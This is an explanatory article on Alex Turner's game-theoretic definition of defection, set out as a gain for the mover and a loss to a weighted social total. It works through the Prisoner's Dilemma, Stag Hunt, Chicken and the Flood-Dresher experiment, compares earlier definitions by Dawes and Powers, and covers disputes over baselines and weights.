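# "What counts as defection?": Alex Turner's game-theoretic definition and its test cases

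## The definition and what follows from it

In game theory, defection usually means the selfish move in a situation where the players as a group would do better if nobody made it. The word is associated with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a story about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story and the name. Economists, biologists and psychologists have since applied the word to overgrazing, pollution and cheating in trade. In most of that work, whoever draws up the game labels one of the moves "Defect" before the analysis begins.

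In *What counts as defection?*, Alex Turner, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, proposed a test to replace the label. He published the post on 12 July 2020 on the discussion site LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. The test takes a finite game, a starting point, and a rule for adding up the players' payoffs, and determines whether any action a player might switch to counts as defection.

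Turner's earlier work concerned power-seeking by a single agent, and he had planned to spend that summer working under the AI researcher Andrew Critch on what power means when there are several agents. He recalled in a comment on midco and TurnTrout's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021) that he "ended up understanding defection instead". The AI researcher Michael Dennis proposed the formal definition, and Abram Demski, also an AI researcher, suggested restricting its weights to non-negative numbers. Turner thought he might publish the material later as part of something larger, and put it online in case that took a while.

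### A game in one table

A finite game in normal form has a finite list of players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for every combination of actions. The players choose once, at the same time. The numbers represent how much a player values an outcome overall, not just in money.

Take two herders, Ann and Ben, who share a pasture. Ann can keep her herd as it is or add a cow. Ben can keep his or add a goat. The pasture can bear one more animal but not two. With made-up numbers, and Ann's payoff first in each cell:

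| | Ben keeps | Ben adds a goat |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps** | 4, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Ann adds a cow** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

Instead of settling on one action, a player can use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Its value to a player is the expected payoff, the average weighted by those probabilities. If Ben keeps his herd as it is with probability 3/4, Ann's expected payoff is 3.5 if she keeps hers (three quarters of 4 plus one quarter of 2) and 4.5 if she adds the cow. A strategy profile lists what every player does, whether or not anyone randomizes.

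A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. "Ann adds, Ben keeps" is one: Ann would drop from 6 to 4 by giving up the cow, and Ben would drop from 1 to 0 by adding a goat. "Ann keeps, Ben adds" is another. "Both keep" is not, although it looks like the decent arrangement, because either herder could get 6 by breaking it. (Some authors reserve the word for strict equilibria, where any lone change makes the player worse off. Here it is enough that no lone change brings a gain.)

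Turner defines a Pareto improvement as a change that leaves no player worse off, without the usual textbook requirement that somebody also be better off. If both players have added an animal and ruined the pasture, Ann can take her cow back and move the payoffs from 0, 0 to 2, 6, which is better for both.

### The two conditions

Informally, a player defects by raising their own payoff at the group's expense. To make this exact, Turner fixes two things in advance. One is a baseline profile **s**, the strategy profile from which somebody departs. In it, sᵢ is player i's own strategy and s₋ᵢ is everybody else's. The other is a utility weighting, a non-negative number αⱼ for each player j that fixes how much j's payoff counts in the group total. Player i's action a is then a defection against that baseline and that weighting if both of these hold:

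- Personal gain: Pᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > Pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)
- Social loss: Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ αⱼPⱼ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

An action by player i is a formal defection if it raises player i's expected payoff while the other players' strategies stay the same, and lowers the weighted total of all players' expected payoffs, including player i's. The action's name in the payoff table doesn't affect whether it qualifies.

Suppose both herders keep their herds as they are, and their payoffs count equally. Adding a cow raises Ann's payoff from 4 to 6 but lowers the total from 8 to 7, so it is a formal defection. Adding a goat also raises Ben's payoff by 2, but it lowers Ann's by the same amount and leaves the total at 8, so it is not a defection. Turner's definition requires the total to fall, which excludes pure transfers, even though many people would call taking from a neighbour defection. The same conditions apply to expected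 payoffs when a herder randomizes. If Ben keeps with probability 3/4, adding the cow raises Ann's expected payoff from 3.5 to 4.5 and lowers the expected total from 8 to 5.25, so it is still a defection.

The baseline and the weighting are both inputs to the definition, and neither has to be fair or optimal. "Ann adds, Ben keeps", which gives her 6 and him 1, can serve as the baseline just as the even split can. Changing either input can change the verdict on an action. Adding the cow is a defection if Ben is keeping, but not if he has already added his goat, because Ann's payoff would then fall from 2 to 0. If Ann's payoff counts double, the even split is worth 2·4 + 4 = 12. From there, adding the cow raises the total to 13 and adding the goat lowers it to 10, so adding the cow is no longer a defection and adding the goat becomes one.

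Turner suggests that the weights might come from a perceived social agreement, the result of bargaining, or a wish to give less weight to a "utility monster" with enormous payoffs, but the definition doesn't specify how to choose them. It also works only if payoffs can be compared across players, an assumption several readers later disputed.

Turner also defines cooperation, which takes place when a strategy profile is maintained despite the opportunity for defection. Ann and Ben cooperate while both keep, since Ann is passing up the cow. If they had settled into "Ann adds, Ben keeps", they would not be cooperating, because neither would be passing up anything. Cooperation is a property of the whole profile, not of one player or one move. The wording is slightly loose. Turner first says that a game has an "opportunity for defection" if any profile and any weighting allow one. On that reading,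 even a stable, lopsided equilibrium would count as cooperation as long as somebody could have defected from some other profile. The sensible reading is that the opportunity must exist against the profile the players are maintaining.

### Four general results

Turner states four results and omits the proofs as obvious. The proofs are short, but they rest on different assumptions about the weights, and it is easy to lose track of which result needs which assumption.

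Turner shows that constant-sum games, in which one side can only gain what the other loses, offer no opportunity for defection under equal weighting. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2006), in *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, define a two-player game as constant-sum if the two payoffs add up to the same constant c in every outcome. When c is zero, the game is zero-sum. With more players, the sum includes all their payoffs. If every player has weight α, the weighted total is αc both before and after a deviation, so it cannot fall.

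Defection becomes possible again when the weights are unequal. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and Player 1 wins a point from Player 2 if the coins match and loses a point to Player 2 if they differ. Suppose Player 1 has a weight of 1, Player 2 has a weight of 2, and the baseline is a mismatch. The payoffs are −1 and 1, for a weighted total of 1. If Player 1 turns the coin over, the payoffs become 1 and −1 and the weighted total drops to −1, so the move is a formal defection. Player 2 can never defect, because a gain of g for Player 2 changes the total by 2g − g, which is positive. In any two-player constant-sum game with unequal weights, a player's gain is a defection exactly when that player has the smaller weight.

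The constant-sum result also reveals a slip in the post. Turner remarks that under equal weighting, social loss is equivalent to the action's not being a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. If players could transfer payoff one for one, this would mean that the total rises. Social loss requires the total to fall, but an action that leaves the total unchanged also fails to be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. Ben's goat is such a case, since compensating Ann would use up his whole gain of 2. If the remark replaced the condition, Ben would be a defector, and so would anyone who ever gained anything in an equally weighted constant-sum game, which contradicts Turner's result. The remark holds if "improvement" has the same weak sense as in Turner's "Pareto improvement", so that breaking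 even after compensation is enough. That is not the usual sense, though, and the proofs use the inequality.

Pareto improvements are never defections under Demski's restriction that no weight is negative. No payoff falls in a Pareto improvement, so no term αⱼPⱼ in the sum can fall, and neither can the sum. With negative weights, the result can fail. If Ann has a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of −1, and Ann takes back her cow from the ruined pasture, the payoffs rise from 0, 0 to 2, 6, but the weighted total falls from 0 to 2 − 6 = −4, so she defects even though both of them gain. The result still holds with weights of zero, but a player with zero weight doesn't count in the group's total, so anyone can gain without defecting if that player is the only one who loses.

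As a special case, defection is impossible in common-payoff games, where all players share one payoff function. Any gain for one player is the same gain for all, so it is a Pareto improvement and therefore not a defection under any non-negative weighting. The payoffs must be identical, not just highest at the same outcome, since players in the Stag Hunt agree on the best outcome and can still defect. Joel Leibo, a researcher on multi-agent learning, pointed out to Turner that the results on constant-sum and common-payoff games together capture the proverb that all's fair in love and war. The constant-sum result, which corresponds to war, is still subject to the caveat about weights.

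Finally, there is no opportunity for defection against a Nash equilibrium, even one that is terrible for the group. By definition, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the personal gain condition fails whatever the weights are, even if some are negative. The result covers only one player deviating at a time, and the definition does not apply to two players who break an equilibrium together. The converse does not hold, because an outcome can offer no opportunity for defection without being an equilibrium. When both herders have added an animal, either one gains by backing down, so this is not an equilibrium. But backing down raises the total from 0 to 8 or 7, so it is not defection.

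### Earlier definitions

Turner writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had formalized defection, even though the Prisoner's Dilemma is central to several sciences. For the informal idea, he quotes *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by the LessWrong writer philh, where defecting means to "take some value for yourself, but destroy value in the process". He also cites *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making* (1974), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had gone further than the informal idea.

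Dawes considers N players with identical payoffs and two choices, C and D. Let C(m) be what a cooperator gets when m players cooperate, and D(m) what a defector gets. One of his conditions is D(m) > C(m+1): however many others cooperate, a player does better by choosing D than by joining them. Another, which he takes over from a 1973 paper by Hamburger, is

(m+1)C(m+1) + (N−m−1)D(m+1) > mC(m) + (N−m)D(m).

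The left side is the group's total with m+1 cooperators and the right side is the total with m, so each switch from C to D lowers the total. The two conditions are personal gain and social loss, with equal weights, for every such switch. Dawes gives the example of ten people who each graze a 1,000-pound bull on a common pasture, where an eleventh bull would bring every animal down to 900 pounds. The owner who adds it has 1,800 pounds instead of 1,000, a gain of 800. The other nine lose 100 each, so the group loses 100 overall. In a footnote, Dawes adds that if the loss did not outweigh the gain, the result would be mere redistribution and scarcely a dilemma. The same distinction separates Ben's goat from Ann's cow. *Smale Strategies For The N-Person Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), which also predates Turner's definition, assumes both that a cooperator gains by switching and that the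 average payoff rises with the number of cooperators.

Dawes does not use the pair to define defection. He calls D "defecting" from the outset, and a social dilemma requires only that D always give a player a higher payoff and that everyone do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The condition on the total is optional, and he still calls D defecting in a four-person game that violates it. In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) later gave a reason for leaving the condition out. Defining dilemmas by the size of the harm to others would require comparing payoffs between people, and it is hard to weigh a driver's convenience during a pollution alert against a cyclist's lungs. His own definition compares each person's payoffs only with that same person's other payoffs. So the more general definition was missing partly because Dawes, who was well placed to write it, preferred not to assume that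 payoffs can be compared between people.

*Defection* (Powers, 2017), an entry in an encyclopedia of evolutionary psychology, comes closer to defining the act itself, as an action that can increase an individual's payoff but results in a socially inefficient outcome. Its section on formalizing this covers only symmetric two-player games, in which both players have the same options and payoffs. Such a game has four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P (without a subscript, unlike the payoff function Pᵢ) is the punishment for mutual defection, T is the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Where mutual cooperation gives the highest total, there is a social dilemma if T > R, P > S, or both. The game is Chicken if only the first condition holds, the Stag Hunt if only the second holds, and the Prisoner's Dilemma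 if both hold.

Powers's one-line definition differs from Turner's because "inefficient" compares the outcome with the best one available, whereas social loss compares it with the baseline. If Ben is the one who takes back his goat from the ruined pasture, his payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the total rises from 0 to 7, which is still short of the possible 8. Taken literally, Powers's definition makes Ben a defector, since he has gained and the outcome is inefficient. Turner's definition does not, which seems the better answer.

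Turner's claim of novelty is therefore too strong for the idea but about right for the general case. Both inequalities appear in a work from the 1970s that he cites. However, none of these earlier works covers players with different payoffs, more than two actions, randomized baselines or unequal weights, and none treats defection as a relation between an action and a starting point instead of a fixed property of a move. Each extension is easy once somebody thinks of it, and Turner himself wrote in a later review that the formalization "feels obvious in hindsight". Defection is still sometimes treated as a fixed property. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a study of social dilemmas that unfold over many steps, defines such a dilemma with two sets of policies "said to implement cooperation and defection" and leaves the modeller to decide which policies belong in each. The modeller could use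 Turner's inequalities for part of that sorting after choosing a baseline and a set of weights.

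## Verdicts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken

In *What counts as defection?*, Turner proves that formal defection is possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken under equal weighting. This means only that each game has some baseline from which a player can defect. The payoffs determine which baselines these are, and some of the resulting verdicts are surprising.

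One table can represent all three games. C stands for keeping silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, hunting stag in Stag Hunt or swerving in Chicken, and D stands for confessing, hunting hare or driving straight. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | R, R | S, T |
| **Player plays D** | T, S | P, P |

Suppose the other player chooses C with probability p. A player who switches from C to D then changes

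- their own payoff by p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)
- the total by p(T + S − 2R) + (1 − p)(2P − T − S)

The switch is a formal defection when the player's own payoff rises and the total falls. Turner treats each game separately, but all the bounds in the post follow from these two expressions. They also cover a player who was already mixing C and D, because moving from a mix to pure D shrinks both changes by the same factor and doesn't change their signs.

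The opposite switch, from D to C, is never a formal defection in any of the three games. It gives the other player R instead of S, or T instead of P, and neither change leaves them worse off in any of the games. So if the switch helps the player who makes it, it is a Pareto improvement, which Turner's general result rules out as defection. Turner doesn't draw this consequence in the post, but it is a point in favour of the traditional labels, because "Defect" is the only move that can be a defection, though whether it is one depends on where the players start.

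### Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S. Both T − R and P − S are positive, so switching to D always raises the player's own payoff. Whether the switch counts as defection therefore depends only on whether it lowers the total payoff.

Turner's first example has T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A player who switches from mutual cooperation to D raises their own payoff from 3 to 4 and lowers the total from 3 + 3 = 6 to 4 + 0 = 4, so the move is a defection. If the other player then switches to D, their payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the total falls from 4 to 1 + 1 = 2, so that move is also a defection. The table gives these two steps for this example, Turner's second example, and a third set of payoffs that is not in the post.

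| Payoffs | Total when one player leaves mutual cooperation | Total when the exploited player switches to D |
|---|---|---|
| T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 (Turner) | 6 to 4: defection | 4 to 2: defection |
| T = 8, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 (Turner) | 6 to 8: not a defection | 8 to 2: defection |
| T = 5, R = 4, P = 3, S = 0 (not in the post) | 8 to 5: defection | 5 to 6: not a defection |

Only the bottom row matches the ordinary view that the first betrayer is guilty and the victim who stops cooperating is innocent. With T = 8, the verdicts are reversed. The betrayer gains 5 and the victim loses 3, so the group is better off. The victim then lowers the total payoff by 6 to recover 1.

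Turner's proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma has two cases. If 2R > T + S, a player who leaves mutual cooperation lowers the total payoff. Otherwise, T + S ≥ 2R > 2P, because R > P, so the exploited player lowers the total by ceasing to cooperate. At least one of these two moves is therefore always a defection, and sometimes both are.

A story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how odd the verdict on the exploited player can be. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can give their cap away or keep it. If each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 3 and both together at 4, the payoffs are exactly those of Turner's first example. Suppose that Bill gives Rose his cap and Rose keeps hers. If Bill switches to keeping his cap, he gets 1 instead of 0, and Rose gets 1 instead of 4. He has formally defected, because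 he gains while the total payoff falls from 4 to 2, the blue cap being worth more to Rose than to him. But hardly anyone would call Bill the defector for no longer giving a cap to somebody who gives him nothing.

Turner's definition of cooperation makes this stranger, because it counts Rose and Bill as cooperating while Bill keeps handing over his cap for nothing. Bill could defect and doesn't, and the definition applies to the whole strategy profile, so Rose is part of the cooperation even though she plays the move labelled "Defect". Turner doesn't mention this case. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, the same arrangement would not be cooperation. Bill's switching to "Defect" would raise the total payoff, so it wouldn't count as defection, and Rose has no defection available either.

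Mutual D is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player defects by staying there or by leaving, although in Turner's first example the players' payoffs total 2 when they could total 6. The players aren't cooperating either, since neither gives anything up.

The three rows of the table match distinctions that philh drew in *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted eight days before Turner's definition. The post calls the two moves by the neutral names "Krump" and "Flitz", and sorts symmetric games by the order of the individual payoffs and the order of the totals 2R, T + S and 2P. philh's usual Prisoner's Dilemma has 2R > T + S > 2P (the top row). If 2P > T + S (the bottom row), philh is still happy to call the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If T + S > 2R (the middle row), philh suggests the name "Too Many Cooks", for a game in which people would rather go hungry than cook alone but prefer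 spoiled broth to no broth.

A commenter replied that Too Many Cooks should still count as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual D is its only equilibrium, and the lone cook is tempted to stop, which lowers the total payoff. This is the second case of Turner's proof. philh saw the sense in the suggestion but hesitated to endorse it, because the two games call for different social rules. Punishing whoever defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma is reasonable, but punishing whoever doesn't cook could prevent an arrangement that is better for the group. Turner's definition partly supports both views, since the first person to stop cooking doesn't defect, but the lone cook who then stops does.

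In the encyclopedia's terms, the middle row is an "impure" Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players can do better than mutual cooperation by randomizing independently. If each plays C with probability 3/4, each expects

(9/16)·3 + (3/16)·0 + (3/16)·8 + (1/16)·1 = 3.25,

which beats the 3 from always cooperating. (Taking turns would be better still, at an average of 4 each, but requires repeated play.) Now suppose one of them switches to D outright. That player's expected payoff jumps from 3.25 to 6.25, and the other's drops from 3.25 to 0.25. The total stays at 6.5, so this is not a formal defection. It is a pure transfer, like Ben's goat, only much larger.

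Some authors avoid the middle row by making R ≥ ½(T + S) part of the definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The encyclopedia entry names this condition after Rapoport, Chammah and Axelrod, who used it. The entry's author knows of no definition that includes the matching condition P ≤ ½(T + S), which excludes the bottom row. When both inequalities are strict, every switch from C to D lowers the total, as in Dawes's optional condition. Turner's definition then counts every such switch as defection, even when the player switching is a victim who stops cooperating.

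### Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch hares alone. Turner requires the payoffs to satisfy R > T ≥ P > S. If both hunt stag, neither gains by leaving, and if both hunt hare, neither gains by going after a stag alone. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so neither allows a defection. Defection becomes possible when a hunter doubts that the other will hunt stag. In a short story near the start of Turner's post, a hunter wonders whether a companion, Carla, will turn up, imagines facing the herd alone, and decides not to risk it.

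Let p be the probability that the other hunter goes for stag. Switching from stag to hare brings a personal gain when

(1 − p)(P − S) > p(R − T),

which rearranges to

p < (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

The total falls when

2pR + (1 − p)(T + S) > p(T + S) + 2(1 − p)P,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > ½ · [(P − S) + (P − T)] / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Hare hunting is formally a defection between these two bounds. The upper bound lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the lower bound is at most half of it because P − T is zero or negative. There is therefore always a gap between them, which proves Turner's theorem. The encyclopedia's version of the game also allows P to be greater than T, but there is still a gap because the only requirement is T > S.

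| Payoffs | Hare pays if | Total falls if | Hare is a formal defection if |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1 (Turner) | p < 1/2 | p > 0 | 0 < p < 1/2 |
| R = 4, T = P = 2, S = 1 (not in the post) | p < 1/3 | p > 1/6 | 1/6 < p < 1/3 |
| R = 5, T = 4, P = 2, S = 1 (not in the post) | p < 1/2 | p > −1/4, so always | 0 ≤ p < 1/2 |

In Turner's example, suppose the other player hunts stag with probability p = 1/4. Hunting stag gives the hunter an expected payoff of ¼·4 + ¾·1 = 1.75, and hunting hare gives ¼·3 + ¾·2 = 2.25. Switching from stag to hare lowers the two players' expected total from ¼·8 + ¾·4 = 5 to ¼·4 + ¾·4 = 4. The post gives the condition for defection as p < 1/2, which is slightly too wide. At p = 0, the switch still gains the hunter 1, but it isn't defection because the total stays at 4 (3 + 1 before, 2 + 2 after).

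A reader on LessWrong objected that a table like this isn't a Stag Hunt, because someone who hunts hare should gain nothing when the other hunts stag, which would mean T = P. Turner replied that the two versions are equivalent, because in both a hunter wants to hunt stag if the other does and hare if the other doesn't. The incentives are the same, but the verdicts differ. In the row with T = P, a hunter who is nearly certain that the other will hunt hare can switch to hare without defecting. At p = 1/10, switching raises the hunter's payoff from 1.3 to 2 and the total from 0.8 + 2.7 = 3.5 to 0.3 + 3.6 = 3.9. The total rises because the stag will probably escape anyway, and a hunter who waits for it goes without a hare.

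With R = 5, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, even a hunter who is certain of being deserted defects, under Turner's definition, by leaving to hunt hares. If the deserted hunter stays, they get 1 and the deserter gets 4, for a total of 5. If they leave, the deserter no longer has the hares to themselves, so each hunter gets 2 and the total falls to 4. This is the Stag Hunt's counterpart to Bill and his cap. It arises whenever mutual hare hunting has the lowest total of all the outcomes, a possibility that philh's classification also mentions.

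One reader of Turner's post noticed the difference, pointing out that the lower bound is zero or negative when T − P is at least as large as P − S. The Stag Hunt could then be divided into two games. When this condition holds, hunting hare would be defection however pessimistic a hunter was about the other, and when it fails, enough pessimism would make hunting hare non-defection. This is right except when the two differences are equal, as they are in Turner's own example. The lower bound is then exactly zero, and a hunter who is certain of being deserted can hunt hare without lowering the total.

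The reader spoke of a hunter's "credence" that the other will hunt stag, and Turner has also explained the game in terms of what a player thinks. In the definition, though, p is part of the baseline and is the probability that the other hunter actually hunts stag. The difference matters when a hunter is wrong. Suppose Carla will definitely hunt stag, but her companion thinks the chance is one in four and hunts hares instead. With Turner's payoffs, the companion gets 3 instead of 4, and the group's total falls from 8 to 4. This is not formally defection, because the companion did not gain from it.

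A hunter who has no idea what the other will do might treat the two possibilities as equally likely. At p = 1/2, switching to hare changes the expected total by P − R, which is negative in every Stag Hunt. Hare is therefore a formal defection whenever it is the better choice for the hunter at these odds, which happens when T + P > R + S. The encyclopedia calls a Stag Hunt that meets this condition a "stag hunt dilemma". In its example, R = 4, T = P = 3 and S = 0, so hunting hare raises the hunter's expected payoff from 2 to 3 and lowers the expected total from 5.5 to 4.5. Many people would call that caution, and readers later argued about whether such a hunter has betrayed anyone.

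### Chicken

Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can turn aside or drive ahead. The payoffs satisfy T > R ≥ S > P, with P for the crash. Let p be the probability that the other driver turns. The two conditions come from the same expressions as before, but the inequalities point the other way. Driving ahead instead of turning brings a personal gain when

p(T − R) > (1 − p)(S − P),

that is, when

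p > (S − P) / [(T − R) + (S − P)].

The total falls when

(1 − p)(T + S − 2P) > p(T + S − 2R),

that is, when

p < ½ · [(S − P) + (T − P)] / [(T − R) + (S − P)].

Because T > S, the upper bound is always above the lower one. The lower bound is also below 1, so driving ahead is always a formal defection for some values of p, which is Turner's theorem for Chicken. The lower bound is above 0 because a driver who is certain that the other won't turn gains nothing by driving ahead.

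For the numerical example in the post, Turner gives the interval 10/11 < p < 21/22. The payoffs T = 1, R = S = 0 and P = −10 produce it:

- lower bound: 10 / (1 + 10) = 10/11
- upper bound: ½ · (10 + 11) / (1 + 10) = 21/22

Any other payoffs with the same two bounds are these numbers multiplied by a positive constant, shifted by a constant, or both.

The interval is narrow because driving ahead offers the driver and the group the same gain but different losses. If the other driver turns, the driver gains 1 by driving ahead and the other loses nothing, since R = S. If the other driver doesn't turn, the crash lowers the driver's payoff by 10, from 0 to −10, and the other's by 11, from 1 to −10, so the group loses 21. Driving ahead therefore raises the driver's expected payoff if the odds that the other turns are better than 10 to 1, but it raises the group's only if they are better than 21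 to 1. It is a defection when the odds are between those two values.

At p = 0.93, driving ahead is a defection, because it raises the driver's expected payoff from 0 to 0.93 − 0.70 = 0.23 but lowers the total from 0.07 to 0.93 − 1.40 = −0.47. At p = 0.97, the driver gets 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67 and the total rises from 0.03 to 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37. Driving ahead is then no longer a defection, because a crash is so unlikely that the expected damage to both drivers is smaller than the gain. Under this definition, a driver has a better defence the more confident they are that the other will give way, but most people would not judge a Chicken player that way.

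That defence works here because a driver who turns gets the same payoff whether the other turns or goes straight. If turning alone lowers that payoff enough that 2R > T + S, the upper bound is above 1, and going straight is a defection even when the other driver is certain to turn. For example, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, which are not the post's numbers, the bounds are 1/2 and 5/4. If one driver goes straight when both would otherwise have turned, that driver's payoff rises from 3 to 4 and the total falls from 6 to 5. Ann's extra cow is a defection for the same reason.

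philh puts both kinds of game under one heading, the "Farmer's Dilemma", in which each of two people would like the other to do the work but would sooner do it alone than leave it undone. A commenter preferred to keep the name Chicken for games with T + S > 2R and to call the rest Hawk/Dove. Apart from exact ties, this is also where Turner's definition draws the line: leaving mutual restraint is a defection in the commenter's Hawk/Dove and not in the commenter's Chicken.

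The same commenter described Chicken as a game with no outcome that is both fair and best for the group unless the players can coordinate their randomizing, as drivers do at a traffic light. One driver gets a green light and the other a red, with each equally likely to get the green. In Turner's strategy profiles, players can only randomize independently, so a traffic light can't serve as a baseline unless the modeller builds the signal into the game. With the signal built in, obeying it is an equilibrium with no opportunity for defection, because a driver who ran the red light would get −10 instead of 0, and one who stopped at a green light would get 0 instead of 1.

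## Disputes over the baseline and the weights

Turner's definition determines whether an action is defection once someone has chosen a baseline and a set of weights. Most of the objections on LessWrong were about where these inputs could come from and how useful the result is when the players would choose different ones.

### Comparing one player's gain with another's loss

With two players, the social loss condition is a single comparison. If player i's move gains i an amount g and costs player j an amount l, the weighted total changes by αᵢg − αⱼl. The move is therefore a formal defection exactly when

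αᵢg < αⱼl.

Under equal weighting, this means the loss is larger than the gain. But in game theory, a player's payoffs normally represent only that player's preferences, and doubling all of them leaves those preferences unchanged. In the pasture game, doubling Ann's payoffs has the same effect on the total as doubling her weight, so her extra cow is no longer a defection and Ben's goat becomes one. "Equal weighting" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a common unit for the two herders' payoffs.

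One commenter warned that assuming comparability makes the definition much more limited than ordinary game theory and suspected that few real situations would fit it. Turner agreed that the assumption was strong and promised to add a note.

Another commenter, jimmy, gave the example of a visitor who takes some milk from somebody who isn't home and leaves potatoes in exchange. The question is how many potatoes make this cooperation rather than theft. Suppose the milk is worth 6 to the visitor and 4 to the owner, and each potato is worth 1 to either of them. A visitor who leaves n potatoes gains 6 − n, and the owner loses 4 − n. If the two people count equally, the visitor can take the milk for nothing without defecting, because it is worth more to the visitor. If the owner counts double, leaving fewer than two potatoes is a defection, and if the owner counts triple, leaving fewer than three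 is. With four or more potatoes, the owner loses nothing, so the weights no longer matter.

jimmy thought that a market down the street would make the comparison easy, while two people on a desert island would have no agreed measure. A market does give both of them a price, and a way to pay compensation. It doesn't settle the weights, though, since the same sum of money can matter more to one person than to the other.

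In one of Turner's examples, a spy leaks secrets, which benefits the spy and Russia and defects against America. A commenter replied that a spy can benefit Russia and the world more than they hurt the average American. Suppose the spy gains 1, Russia gains 5 and America loses 4. With equal weights, the total rises by 2, so the leak isn't a defection. If Russia's weight is zero, the total falls by 3, so the leak is a defection. "Against America" must therefore mean that Russia's gain isn't counted. A draft summary of the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* made this explicit by defining defection against a coalition that includes the defector. The same leak can then be a defection against one coalition but not against a larger one, which seems to describe spying fairly well.

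### AA and JW

jimmy also cited the experiment in which Flood and Dresher introduced the Prisoner's Dilemma. In January 1950, they had two people play the same game 100 times, communicating only through their moves. The players were Armen Alchian of UCLA (AA) and John D. Williams of RAND (JW). Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs, which were in pennies. AA's comes first in each cell:

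| | JW cooperates | JW defects |
|---|---|---|
| **AA cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **AA defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, AA cooperated 68 times and JW 78 times. Roth reports that AA earned 40 cents and JW 65. These four numbers are consistent only with both players cooperating in 60 rounds, AA alone defecting in 18, JW alone defecting in 8, and both defecting in 14.

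Mutual cooperation paid JW twice as much as AA, so AA occasionally defected to even things out, and JW punished him for it. Each player kept a log. JW called AA "a shady character" in his, and AA complained in his own, "He won't share. He'll punish me for trying!" jimmy thought AA believed he was cooperating in the larger game and only asking for a fair share, but was mistaken about what was fair.

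The weight rule gives these verdicts for a single round:

| Move | Mover gains | Other loses | Formal defection if AA's weight divided by JW's is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA leaves mutual cooperation | 0.5 | 2 | below 4 |
| JW leaves mutual cooperation | 1 | 1.5 | above 2/3 |
| AA stops cooperating while JW defects | 1 | 1.5 | below 3/2 |
| JW stops cooperating while AA defects | 1.5 | 1 | above 3/2 |

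If a penny counts the same for both players, AA defects when he leaves mutual cooperation, and JW doesn't defect by refusing to cooperate with a defecting AA. That is roughly how JW saw it. But JW retaliated on the following move, and if AA had gone back to cooperating by then, JW's punishment also counted as defection under the formal definition.

AA's side of the argument is easier to express as a baseline than as a weighting, because he wanted equal earnings and no weighted sum rewards equality as such. If AA defects in one round out of five and JW always cooperates, each earns 60 cents over 100 rounds. AA's occasional defections are not a departure if this pattern is the baseline, but compared with constant cooperation, they earn AA an extra 10 cents and cost JW 40. Compared with mutual defection, which would have paid AA nothing and JW 50 cents, both men came out ahead.

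In *fairness vs goodness*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) sided with JW, arguing that people often face unfair games and do best by maximizing the total. He added that society should want JW to slip AA a bribe. If both had always cooperated and JW had then paid AA 25 cents, each would have ended with 75 cents, which both should prefer to 60. The experiment's rules did not provide for such a payment.

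All this treats each round as a separate game. John Nash objected to doing so when he commented on the experiment, in remarks that Roth reprints. Nash saw the 100 rounds as one large game, in which a strategy is a complete plan that includes reactions to the other player. This changes the verdict on AA. Suppose JW's plan is to answer each defection by defecting once, and AA defects once and then returns to cooperating. AA gets 1 and then −1 over the two rounds, when cooperating twice would have given him 0.5 and 0.5. He has lost by it, so this isn't a formal defection, although it also cost JW a penny. (Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comments and kept to their own interpretation.)

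### Whether free weights constrain anything

Turner intended the definition to identify defection under a given weighting, so he didn't regard the choice of weights as a problem for it. The definition made no claim about what is fair or where the weights should come from. jimmy called this a particularly large limitation, because anyone accused of defecting could claim to be more deeply affected than the other player, choose weights to match, and escape the charge. Turner answered that the definition was "meant to be descriptive, not prescriptive".

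That reply is reasonable for somebody who wants to classify behaviour under stated assumptions, but it is less help to AA and JW, who are arguing about the assumptions. Still, jimmy's objection goes too far, for a reason that did not come up in the exchange. The same weighting applies to both players, and no weighting excuses both men's departures from mutual cooperation. AA can excuse his own only by giving himself at least four times JW's weight, and at that ratio any departure by JW is a defection.

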